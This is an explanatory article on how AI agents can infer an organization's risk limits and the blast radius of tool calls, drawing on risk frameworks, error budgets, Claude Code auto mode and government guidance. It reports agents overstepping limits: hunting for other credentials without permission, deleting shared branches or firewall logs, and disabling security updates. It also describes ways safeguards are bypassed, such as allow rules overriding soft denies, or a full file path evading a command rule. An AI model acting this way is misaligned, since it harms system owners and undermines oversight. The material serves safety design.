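# How deployed AI agents can learn an organization's risk appetite and the blast radius of their actions

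## What risk appetite and blast radius mean, and why an agent does not know them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools to run commands on a computer, change database records or send messages. Each use of a tool, such as running one command, is a tool call. *When AI agents go rogue* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that companies connect agents to customer records, ticketing systems, code repositories and financial software. An agent with this access makes many small decisions that carry risk for the company. It may restart a server while customers are using it, or delete a file that looks unused.

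Whether such a tool call is a good idea depends partly on the organization and partly on the action. Risk managers use "risk appetite" to mean the amount and kind of risk an organization is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything an action could damage if it goes wrong. A person who tells an agent to tidy up old files usually mentions neither, so the agent has to work from whatever else it can find.

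### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

The risk terms come from COSO, a private-sector committee sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). COSO defines risk appetite as the amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organization is willing to accept in pursuit of value. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), written for COSO, explains how a company arrives at one. COSO later changed the wording to "types and amount of risk", which also appears in NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite*. Adding "types" matters because an organization can accept a lot of one type of risk and hardly any of another.

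Risk tolerance applies the appetite to a particular objective. COSO defines it as the acceptable variation around that objective, preferably in the same units. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of each for a company's email. The appetite is that email should work for the large majority of any 24 hours. The tolerance is that no interruption during core hours may last more than five minutes. An agent that knew only the appetite could justify a ten-minute restart at eleven in the morning, since email would still work for most of the day. The tolerance rules out that restart but sets no limit outside core hours.

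These terms are not used consistently. The NIST report's glossary defines tolerance as a readiness to bear the risk that remains after the organization has responded to it, and credits the definition to ISO's Guide 73, *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2009). ISO withdrew that guide in November 2023, and its current vocabulary is *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022). Quinn and colleagues also note that an earlier NIST publication used "risk tolerance" for both appetite and tolerance. The meaning of "tolerance" is therefore likely to vary across the policy documents an agent is given. The useful sense for an agent is the narrow one, a specific and preferably measurable limit that applies the appetite to one activity or system.

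Risk capacity is the amount of risk an organization is able to carry, regardless of how much it is willing to carry. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor whose management, with the board's agreement, staked the company on developing one new vehicle. The contractor would have gone out of business if the government had not ordered the vehicle, so in that case its appetite reached its capacity. Appetite is often lower than capacity, as with a shop that could survive a day without its website but may be unwilling to lose it for an hour.

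### Blast radius and reversibility

An action's "blast radius" is how much it affects if it goes wrong, or "the extent of an incident's impact", in the words of a press report quoted in *Blast Radius* (2021), on DSHR's Blog. The term comes from explosives, and cloud engineers gave it this sense. When Amazon started building Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006, its engineers measured availability as the percentage of time a system was up, which leaves out how many customers go down together. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how AWS came to work on making outages rare and short and also on limiting the number of resources and customers each one affects, which the paper calls "blast radius reduction".

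An AWS outage in April 2011 shows why the idea of blast radius took hold. Someone at AWS made a network configuration change incorrectly, and 13% of the storage volumes in one zone became unavailable. (A zone is a group of data centres with its own power and core network, and several zones make up a region.) Volumes that had lost their second copy needed a central control service to decide which remaining copy was the primary. Their requests piled up and the system kept retrying them until the control service faltered. The commands that customers across the region used to manage their storage then faltered too. The worst of the spread came through this shared service, which was not the target of the original change.

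AWS responded by building compartments. Its *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares them to a ship's bulkheads, which confine the water from a breach to one section. The database that Brooker and colleagues built after the 2011 outage consists of many small independent cells, each serving only a few clients.

In cloud design, "blast radius" describes the reach of a failure, but for an agent it means the systems, data and people an action could affect, and how badly. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told TechTarget that it grows with the agent's access. It can also grow after the first error. In the same article, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written on automated incident response, warned that an agent may base further actions on one wrong decision and make matters worse.

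The risk of an action depends heavily on whether it is reversible, meaning that the organization can undo its effects with acceptable expense and delay. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a practical use of this distinction. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a second model screens risky tool calls in place of a human approver. Edits to files inside the project folder skip the screening, partly because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the changes. Deleting cloud storage in bulk is on the default list of actions to block.

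The same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. A company can reverse the deletion of a database if it has a tested backup and can restore it in an hour. If the restore takes a week, and that week is the one before Christmas, the deletion is irreversible for the company's purposes. Disclosure is even harder to undo, because deleting a file that went to the wrong person does not delete the copies that person made.

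### Strict on one harm, relaxed on another

An agent working on an organization's systems can do three kinds of harm. It can disrupt work by changing or removing a file, record or tool, so that staff cannot do their tasks or have to redo them. It can expose data to people or systems that should not have it. It can also cause downtime by stopping a service that others rely on. Security specialists use similar categories. Quinn and colleagues describe cybersecurity risk as the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Exposure is a loss of confidentiality, and downtime is a loss of availability. A loss of integrity, such as corrupted records, mostly affects people by disrupting their work.

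Organizations do not have the same attitude to all three. Rittenberg and Martens describe a university whose managers ranked possible harms from acceptable to unacceptable. They placed extra costs from incompatible computer systems near the acceptable end and weaker IT security much closer to the unacceptable end. The university then approved a new system that offered more processing capacity but might be incompatible with its older ones. Its appetite for the risk of unauthorized access to classified records stayed low, and the new system was acceptable in that respect because managers judged its controls better than the old system's. An agent that knew only about the purchase might conclude that the university was relaxed about computer risks in general, and it would be badly wrong about the records.

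Limits can also differ within a single kind of harm. A health services organization in the same guide aims to treat critically ill emergency patients within 15 minutes and all emergency patients within two hours. Its management accepts that, 5% of the time, patients whose needs are not life-threatening may wait up to four hours. A one-hour wait is therefore a serious failure if the patient is critically ill but within the target for other patients. Telling an agent that the organization is "risk-averse" gives it very little guidance, because it needs to know the limit for the specific kind of harm on the specific system.

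### Two separate unknowns

Before a tool call, an agent may not know what the organization would accept or what the action will do, and it can know one without the other. It may work out that a restart will stop the payment page for four minutes but not know whether the organization would tolerate that. Or it may have a written limit of five minutes of downtime but not know that the restart also stops the warehouse.

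People have the same two gaps in their knowledge. Rittenberg and Martens mention a company that ignored many health and safety regulations and treated the fines as a cost of business. Its appetite for fines was high and clear, but it had failed to grasp that the government could shut its operations down.

An agent also has to learn risk appetite and blast radius from different sources. People decide how much risk is acceptable, above all the system owner (the person or team accountable for the system), who may well not be the person giving the agent its task. Risk frameworks and policies record some of their limits. Blast radius depends on how the systems connect. An agent can partly inspect those connections, and damage formulas can turn what it finds into an estimate.

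Anthropic makes a closely related distinction between two ways a well-meaning agent does damage. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes actions the user would not approve. In an honest mistake, the agent misunderstands the blast radius, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test-only one.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. It does not sort its published examples by type, but two of them fit the definitions well. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, began searching configuration files and settings for other credentials it might use. It understood the goal, but nobody had told it that it could use keys that might belong to a different task, so the search was overeager. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster. The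 agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly authorized a cancellation, but if the job belonged to someone else, the agent was wrong about what its command would affect.

Overeager actions thus mostly come from not knowing what is acceptable, and honest mistakes from not knowing what an action will affect. The match is imperfect, partly because Anthropic's test is whether the user would approve, and a user may approve something the system owner would never allow. Some incidents also involve both gaps. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic classes this as overeager, although it began with a misreading of the instruction.

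Some evidence suggests that recognizing danger and recognizing permission are different skills. Anthropic tested its screening model on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the model let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly took something the user had said or approved earlier as consent for the action. There were only about nine misses, and the test set was made up of overeager actions, so these results do not show how often agents misjudge the blast radius.

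### What a new employee picks up

A new employee starts with much the same gaps and closes many of them without formal instruction. Colleagues mention the server that nobody touches on a Friday and tell stories of past outages. The employee also knows that a serious error will have consequences for them, and asks before doing anything that feels large. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, gives an example in *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), on All Things Distributed. He would wager that every new AWS engineer knows within a week, if not a day, that the company never wants to touch more than one zone at a time. This is a manager's guess rather than a measurement, but the rule is a good example of a limit on blast radius that engineers learn from the culture around them.

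An agent has few of these channels. Its training gives it enough general knowledge to know that deleting a production database is usually a bad idea. But it doesn't chat with colleagues over lunch, and it won't remember last month's outage in its next task unless the organization gives it a memory or a file of notes. It also doesn't face the consequences for errors that make a junior engineer hesitate.

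People can also fail to learn a risk appetite that is conveyed informally. Rittenberg and Martens describe an aerospace supplier whose managers conveyed risk appetite through their actions and performance reviews. As the company grew, new units failed to pick it up, and one division incurred losses because it disregarded a policy without understanding which risk the policy was meant to reduce. People who work side by side pick up unwritten limits easily, but outsiders do not, and an agent starts every task as an outsider.

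### The retailer's old reports

Suppose an online retailer's storage is filling up, and someone in operations tells the company's agent to free some space. The agent finds a large volume (a unit of storage that servers use like a disk) named "reports-old". It can delete the volume, leave it alone, or archive it for 14 days and then delete it.

The name is only weak evidence that the volume holds leftovers, as the "cancel my job" incident shows. The finance team may still open these reports every quarter. Deleting the volume frees the space at once, but the retailer cannot undo the deletion without a usable backup. Leaving it puts no report at risk, but the storage keeps filling up, which risks downtime because a shop with full storage may be unable to record orders.

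Archiving is a compromise that lets anyone who misses the reports within 14 days get them back. But a team that needs them once a quarter may not notice in time, and after the fourteenth day the action is as final as an immediate deletion. If the reports contain customers' names and addresses, the archive must also be at least as well guarded as the original volume, or archiving creates a new exposure.

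To choose well, the agent would need to know how long the finance team could manage without the reports and how willing the retailer is to keep a second copy of customer data. It would also need to know who still reads the volume and whether a backup works. The person who asked for the space may know none of this, because the volume may belong to another team.

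## What written policies and recovery targets tell an agent

The obvious place for an agent to start is the organization's existing documents. Boards approve statements of risk appetite, operations teams set recovery targets for their systems, and companies that deploy agents write rules for them. These documents range from board statements that cover the whole organization to rules that apply to one kind of tool call, such as a ban on deleting a named database. The main difficulty is turning a board's broad statement into a rule that specific.

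### From the board to a single system

The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) sets out how supervisors should expect this chain to work at large banks and other financial firms. The firm's board approves a written statement of the total amount and types of risk the firm will accept. The chief executive and the chief risk and financial officers then translate that statement into targets and constraints for each business line. The Financial Stability Board calls the resulting measures "risk limits" and says they should be measurable and not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". It deliberately avoids the term "risk tolerance", so an agent searching a bank's documents for tolerances may need to look for limits instead. The survey in PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017) found "markedly divergent" practice in how firms put such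 frameworks into operation.

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the NIST report with the email example, describes a similar chain for computer systems. Senior leaders state the appetite, managers of business units turn it into tolerances, and system owners and security officers work out what each system requires. In one example, a government agency's appetite statement calls for protecting mission-critical systems from known vulnerabilities. The matching tolerance gives staff 14 days to patch those systems after the discovery of a flaw with the top severity score of 10. An agent with a list of the mission-critical systems could apply that tolerance almost as written.

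The example risk appetite statement for an internet provider is harder to apply. The provider must install patches by their deadlines to avoid attacks, but it must also test them well and keep the network above agreed service levels. An agent with a patch due tonight and no test results cannot both meet the deadline and test the patch well, and the statement does not rank these two demands.

Quinn and colleagues also describe the options when a risk exceeds the tolerance. Staff can reduce it with security controls, share it through insurance or a contractor, or redesign the system to avoid it. The system owner can also ask the managers above them to reconsider the tolerance. An agent that reaches a limit therefore needs to know who can change it.

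Some organizations express risk appetite on a scale of words. HM Treasury's *Orange Book* is the UK government's general guide to managing risk. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) supplemented it with five levels: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. Public bodies were to choose levels for each of their main types of risk, and to distinguish the optimal position, where they aim to operate, from the tolerable position, where they are willing to operate. An agent could use that distinction, because an organization may tolerate an outcome but still be willing to give something up to avoid it.

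The descriptions of the five levels are much less helpful. On legal risk, a "minimal" organization wants to be "very sure" of winning any challenge, and a "cautious" one wants to be "reasonably sure". On data, a cautious organization accepts that staff need information to work effectively and manages the risk by limiting distribution. An agent could use that description to justify either sending a customer list to a contractor or withholding it.

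The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, instead requires each firm to set a numerical "impact tolerance" for every important service it provides to outsiders. This is the maximum disruption the firm could tolerate, measured in time and, where appropriate, in other units such as the volume of interrupted transactions. It applies at the busiest times as well as ordinary ones.

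An agent could still badly misuse an impact tolerance. Firms set it at the point where further disruption would threaten their safety and soundness, the protection of an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability, so it is closer to risk capacity than to risk appetite. A bank with a 24-hour impact tolerance for payments does not want its agent to stop payments for 20 hours for routine database cleanup.

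Impact tolerances also leave out likelihood. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that a disruption will occur, ignore its cause and probability, and consider one disruption at a time. This is sensible for planning a recovery. But an agent mostly faces small chances of long outages, and it can't use an impact tolerance to judge whether a 1% chance of crossing the limit is acceptable.

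### One statement rewritten as a rule

Another example from Quinn and colleagues fits an online retailer well. A global retail firm states that its customers associate it with reliability, so it must minimize disruptions to customer-facing websites. The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit website outages of up to four hours that affect no more than 5% of customers. Even with these numbers, turning the tolerance into a rule for an agent takes at least six further judgements. The choices in the right-hand column are illustrations, and another careful reader could choose differently.

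| Words in the statement | What they leave open | Choice made for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Regional managers may permit" | Whether the agent may use a manager's authority | A manager approves each outage |
| "website outages" | Whether a slow page or a broken checkout counts | Customers cannot load pages or cannot pay |
| "up to 4 hours" | Whether this is the planned length or the worst case | The work and the time to reverse it must both fit |
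| "no more than 5 %" | Whether outages at the same time count together | Add up all outages in progress |
| "its customers" | Whether to count customers worldwide or in the region | Customers active in the region in the past 30 days |
| No words on frequency | How often such an outage may happen | Once per region in 30 days |

Some of these choices change the limit a great deal. If the firm has ten million customers worldwide and the 5% refers to all of them, the limit is 500,000, so a manager whose region has 400,000 customers could take the whole region offline and stay within the tolerance. If the 5% refers to the region, the limit is 20,000, which is 25 times stricter. The missing frequency matters at least as much, because the statement as written would permit a four-hour outage every day.

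With these choices made, the rule could allow the agent to take a customer-facing website offline only if the regional manager has approved that outage. The work, plus the time needed to reverse it if it fails, must take no more than four hours. No more than 5% of the region's recently active customers may lose access, counting those affected by outages already in progress, and the agent may not cause a second outage in that region within 30 days. If it cannot estimate the outage's length or the number of customers affected, it must ask before acting. Under the broader appetite statement, the firm wants to minimize disruption, so the agent should also choose a less disruptive method if one exists, even when the outage would be within these limits.

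Only the manager's role, the four hours and the 5% come from the published tolerance, which didn't need more detail for its original purpose. Quinn and colleagues imagine the website's system owner using it to decide whether to buy a backup generator, after asking the local power company about past supply failures. The owner has weeks to settle what the words mean, but an agent may face that question several times in an afternoon, so someone with authority over the tolerance needs to settle it beforehand.

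### Targets for recovery, data and change

Operations teams keep numbers for individual systems, and many of these are easier for an agent to use. Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest an activity can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is the target time for restoring a system after a failure. It should be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff may need time after the restart to check the data and catch up on missed work. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data can be lost. If it is 15 minutes, the organization plans to lose no more than the last 15 minutes of changes, so it needs a backup or second copy at least that recent. The Prudential Regulation Authority mentions both objectives among the requirements a firm might set to keep a service within its impact tolerance.

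Suppose a shop's order database has a recovery time objective of one hour and a recovery point objective of 15 minutes. Before changing the database, an agent can check when it was last backed up. If the backup is six hours old, a failed change could lose six hours of orders, 24 times what the objective allows, so the agent should make a fresh copy first. Under these objectives, a change to the database is reversible if staff can restore it within an hour and lose at most 15 minutes of orders. The objectives don't show whether staff can restore it that quickly or have tried.

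Organizations limit exposure by classifying data into levels, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted, with handling rules for each, such as who may receive a file and where staff may store it. A board's risk appetite can depend on these levels. In the university example from Quinn and colleagues, leaders accept that up to 10% of students' laptops may go missing, but only if the university bans sensitive information from them. They have no appetite for losing sensitive data, which a separate data classification policy defines. An agent that has read only the appetite statement does not know which files count as sensitive. Even with both documents, it has to guess about unlabelled files.

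Change freezes are simpler. During a freeze, staff may not alter certain systems without special permission, and retailers often impose one before their busiest season. An agent can check the date and the list of systems without interpreting anything, but it may still be unclear whether deleting an apparently unused storage volume counts as a change. Freezes also commonly allow emergency changes, so the agent needs to know who may declare an emergency.

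### How a partly spent error budget should change caution

An error budget is the amount of failure that a reliability target allows. Google's engineers popularized the idea as a way to decide when a team may release new software and when it should stop and fix things. For example, a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows a service to be down for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. Unlike a recovery objective, which stays the same from week to week, an error budget shrinks with each outage, so an agent can use it to adjust its caution to recent events.

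Suppose a restart normally stops the service for four minutes but has a 5% chance of going wrong and stopping it for 30. The average downtime is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 30 = 5.3 minutes. Whether the restart is acceptable depends on how much of the downtime budget remains.

| Minutes already spent | Minutes left | Left after a normal restart | Left after a failed restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
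| 35 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 21.8 over budget |
| 40 | 3.2 | 0.8 over budget | 26.8 over budget |

When the whole budget is available, even a failed restart keeps the service within its target. Once 35 minutes have been used, the average of 5.3 minutes still fits into the remaining 8.2, but there is a 5% chance of missing the target by a wide margin. An agent that compared only the average with the remaining budget would overlook this risk. At this point, an agent has good reason to look for a method that avoids the restart, or to ask the system owner. Once 40 minutes have been used, even a normal restart breaks the target, so the owner should decide unless waiting would itself cause a longer outage.

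The agent also needs to know how the team measures its budget. Many teams use a rolling window, so old outages eventually stop counting. With a 30-day window, if a 20-minute outage happened 29 days ago, waiting two days restores 20 minutes of budget. Other teams count failed requests instead of minutes. If requests arrive evenly and a tenth of them fail for 40 minutes, the outage uses only four minutes' worth of budget, even if that tenth came from one large customer who lost the service entirely. Colleagues and other agents share the budget, so a release planned for Friday may need everything that remains on Wednesday.

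### Rules written for agents

Companies also write rules specifically for agents. A well-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model screens risky tool calls. By default, the screening model treats only the agent's working folder and the code repository's remote copies as trusted. An organization can extend that trust by describing its systems in ordinary prose, which Anthropic advises writing as if for a new engineer. Some entries name trusted places, such as the company's code repositories, cloud storage and internal web domains. Others describe sensitive systems, including which databases hold personal data, who may see that data, and which servers count as production (the live systems customers use).

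Until an organization fills in the sensitive entries, the screening model uses rough defaults, such as treating any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. Naming specific servers replaces this default, so a company that lists two of its three production servers could leave the third with less protection than before. Similarly, an administrator who writes a new list of blocked actions and omits the placeholder for the built-in rules discards all of that list's built-in rules.

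The block and allow rules work in four tiers, in this order: hard deny, soft deny, allow and explicit user intent. A hard-deny rule always blocks the action. A soft-deny rule blocks it unless an allow rule makes an exception. If no allow rule applies, the user can still clear a soft block by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, which overwrites the shared version of a code branch, but "clean up the repo" does not.

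These tiers rank rules by type, regardless of who wrote them. Developers cannot remove a soft-deny rule that their organization sets centrally, but they can add a personal allow rule, which the screening model treats as an exception to it. Anthropic documents this and warns that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". If the online retailer used a soft-deny rule to block deleting storage volumes, one developer's allow rule for old volumes could cancel it in that developer's sessions. An operations employee could also clear the block by typing "delete the volume reports-old", even if the volume belongs to finance. An explicit request is good evidence of what the user wants, but it does not show that the user has authority over the system.

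An organization can prevent this with a hard-deny rule. It can also add a deny rule to its centrally managed permission settings. Claude Code checks these before the screening model sees the action, and nobody can override them. Permission rules match the text of a command, so they are predictable but can miss the same command written differently. Anthropic notes that a rule against the download program "curl" does not catch the program when it is called by its full file path. The screening model reads prose rules for their meaning and could recognize both forms, but it had a 17% miss rate on overeager actions. If an organization must rule out an action completely, it is safer not to give the agent the access.

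Amazon's AgentCore service can check an agent's tool calls against policies written in Cedar, a formal language for access rules. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. A personal exception of the kind that works in Claude Code would therefore not override an organization's prohibition. Cedar rules can also refer to the details of a call, such as the size of a refund, but an administrator has to foresee which details will matter. A formal rule cannot determine from a user's phrasing whether "clean up old branches" includes the shared ones.

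Rules also have to reach the agent. An organization that distributes Claude Code's settings through Anthropic's servers cannot yet set separate rules for different groups of users. A company that is strict about its finance systems and relaxed about its test servers has to express the difference in the wording of the rules. Claude Code fetches the settings at startup and checks for changes every hour. If the startup fetch fails, it normally uses its last saved copy. On a machine that has never received the settings, it normally starts without them, although any rules an administrator installed on the machine still apply. The organization can make Claude Code refuse to start until it has fresh settings, but then a network failure stops people from using it.

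### What official guidance asks organizations to specify

In guidance published in 2026, governments asked organizations to settle many of these points before deploying agents. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tells organizations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to assess the range of actions an agent can take, whether people can reverse them, and how much the agent decides for itself. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), summarizing the framework's first version, lists further factors, including access to sensitive data and how much error the field of work can tolerate. IMDA says organizations should then restrict the agent's tools and access, and define when a person must approve its actions.

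IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a person reviewing and approving every action to a person only observing. One degree in between lets the agent work alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step. It then needs a person's approval, for example to delete a database or to pay out more than a set sum. The payment example is a good model for a written rule because it names both an action and a threshold. IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale", so organizations have to choose which steps need a person's attention.

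*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more restrictive and advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies recommend giving an agent narrow objectives and explicit "do-not-do" rules, and having it stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. They also recommend policies that name who owns the risk, isolation between systems to limit the blast radius if an agent fails, and human approval where errors would have serious consequences. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their examples of actions that need approval, which are system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records.

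Two of the agencies' scenarios show how an agent can follow its written limits and still do harm. In the first, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In the second, an agent told to maximize uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent that knew its error budget but had no written limit on security risk could make the same mistake.

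Organizations that follow this advice still have to work out most of the details. Terms like "low-risk" and "cautious" give an agent little guidance until the organization decides which records are critical, how large a payment needs approval and how much uncertainty should make the agent stop.

### Totals, conflicts and expired rules

Even a precise limit may apply to a total instead of a single action. The Financial Stability Board defines risk appetite as an aggregate, and a business line's limit is its share of that total. If a company accepts £100,000 a year in losses from operational mistakes, an agent can exceed that limit through deletions that each have an expected loss of only £5. At 200 deletions a day over 250 working days, the expected loss is £250,000. To stay within the limit, the agent would need its own share of the total and a running record of how much it has used. Error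 budgets provide such a record for downtime, but organizations rarely keep one for disrupted work or exposed data.

Limits can also conflict. The Financial Stability Board accepts that a firm may spread its risk appetite over several documents if they form a "coherent whole". UK banks and insurers may have two impact tolerances for the same service, because the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, requires a separate one. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) lets a firm concentrate on the stricter tolerance if the firm can show that it has also considered the PRA's objectives. An agent can reasonably follow the stricter of two limits when both measure the same thing.

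That approach fails when the limits conflict. A privacy policy may require staff to delete customer data after two years, while a finance policy requires them to keep invoices for six. Staff cannot follow both policies if the invoices contain customer data. A strict limit on downtime can also conflict with the need for accurate data. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that the underlying data is correct.

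The Government Finance Function discusses a public body with very little appetite for overspending and little for service failures. The body must decide on an investment that would reduce service failures but strain its budget. The guidance advises weighing the two risks and documenting the reasons for the balance chosen. An agent can identify the conflict and set out the options, but the people with authority over both limits should make the choice.

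Rules also go out of date, as did the guidance note behind the five-level scale. HM Treasury says on its website that the government deleted the note and three other documents because they were out of date and linked to superseded guidance. govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages, dates the deletion to 29 July 2026. An agent working from a copy saved in June could not tell from the document that the note had been deleted. It would have to check the original page, or its organization would have to put an expiry date on every policy it gives to agents.

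Outdated permissions can do more damage than outdated documents. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow gains the agent's full access and can change contracts and approve payments. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once at startup, because an "allow" decision may no longer be valid when the agent acts on it.

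A current, clearly worded policy may still misstate what the organization accepts. The Government Finance Function suggests that when a risk stays above the stated appetite and nobody acts to reduce it or sees any urgency, the organization should consider whether its inaction reveals its real appetite. An agent that notices such a gap should report it to the policy's owner rather than adopt the looser standard, which might be a mistake that nobody has fixed yet.

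### The retailer's written limits

Before touching the volume named "reports-old", the online retailer's agent searches the company's documents and finds three limits that may apply. The shop has an availability target of 99.9% over 30 days and has already been down for 31.2 minutes, so 12 minutes of its error budget remain. Finance reporting has a recovery time objective of two working days. Under the data policy, any file with customers' names and addresses is confidential, and copies must have the same access controls as the original. The agent checks the calendar and finds no change freeze in force.

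If the agent leaves the volume alone and full storage stops the shop from recording orders for 20 minutes, the retailer exceeds its error budget by eight minutes. If finance still needs the reports and there is no usable backup, deletion makes the two-day objective impossible to meet. Archiving meets that objective for the first 14 days, as long as staff can restore the archive within two working days and it has the right access controls.

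But none of the documents mentions "reports-old", so the agent does not know whether the finance objective covers it. The documents also do not state how much harm losing the reports would do, so the agent cannot weigh that loss against 20 minutes without orders.

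## Asking an organization about its tolerance in advance

The retailer's managers could supply the figures missing from its documents if someone asked them how bad it would be to go 20 minutes without orders, or to lose the old reports. It is best to ask before the agent starts work, when managers have time to think and consult each other, although the agent can also ask during a task. Economists and psychologists have many ways of measuring attitudes to risk, but most of their evidence comes from individuals deciding about their own money, so it only partly applies to organizations.

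### Expected utility and risk aversion

The usual starting point is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s)

Here s is one way things could turn out, p(s) is its probability, and u(A, s) is the utility of taking action A if s happens.

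An average doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, compares two coin tosses. One wins 10 units of utility or loses 1. The other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average in exchange for a narrower range of outcomes.

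Economists often build this caution into the utility function by making each extra dollar count for less. A common version is constant absolute risk aversion, u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) gives an example with α = 0.01 per dollar. A coin toss for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, but someone with this utility function values it the same as a certain $38, its certainty equivalent. A company with the same α would value a coin toss for $10,000 or nothing at only $69, which is absurd. Anyone measuring an organization's risk aversion therefore has to ask about amounts similar to those the agent will handle.

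The philosopher Lara Buchak instead keeps risk attitude separate from utility. In her theory, a risk-averse person discounts the chance of doing better than the worst case. For example, a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100 is worth 50 on average. Winning is 300 better than losing, but someone who squares the 50% chance of winning gives that gain a weight of only 25%. They value the toss at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 and turn it down. Clatterbuck and colleagues also prefer this separation. It suits an agent working for several people, because two managers may agree that an outage would cost $10,000 and still disagree about whether to accept a 5% chance of one.

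### Gambles, ratings and observed choices

In the standard gamble, a person compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the best outcome for the retailer is that nothing goes wrong, and the worst is a day without a checkout. The head of finance compares losing the old reports for certain with a gamble that causes the outage with probability q and otherwise does no harm. If the two seem equally bad when q is 2%, then losing the reports is 2% as bad as the outage.

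One weakness of this method is that people give extra weight to certain outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with two pairs of bets. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both pairs, choosing the bet that could win $5 million means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no set of utilities can produce both preferences. The finance head's 2% may partly reflect the certainty of the loss.

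On most lines of a lottery list, neither option has a certain payment. In a well-known list by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher payment rises from 10% on the first line to 100% on the tenth. Option A has the higher average payment on the first four lines, and option B has the higher average on the rest. So a risk-neutral person switches from A to B after line four, and a risk-averse person switches later. Depending on the conditions, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% were risk-seeking.

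Simpler still, people can rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, or researchers can observe what they actually do.

Clatterbuck and colleagues judge these methods by validity (whether a method measures the attitude it is supposed to) and reliability (whether it gives consistent results). They consider observed behaviour the most valid, because the choices are real. They rate general self-reports as more reliable than lottery choices and advise developers not to rely on hypothetical lotteries.

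There is strong evidence against relying on hypothetical choices. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would receive the payoffs, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only if the money was real. A manager who accepts an outage on a questionnaire may therefore be less tolerant of a real one. Different methods of measuring caution also rank people differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording matters too, by asking people to choose between two programmes for an epidemic expected to kill 600. When the description counted lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. An agent might likewise get different answers by asking about "saving $500" and "spending $500".

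The case for self-reports rests largely on a survey of 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. People's answers to one general question about taking risks predicted their behaviour fairly well, including in experiments with real payoffs. Memories of specific episodes are less dependable, because people forget the alternatives they had and like to present themselves well. In the survey, a single trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk in areas such as health, driving and finance. The remaining variation matters a great deal to an agent, because an organization can be strict about data and relaxed about delays.

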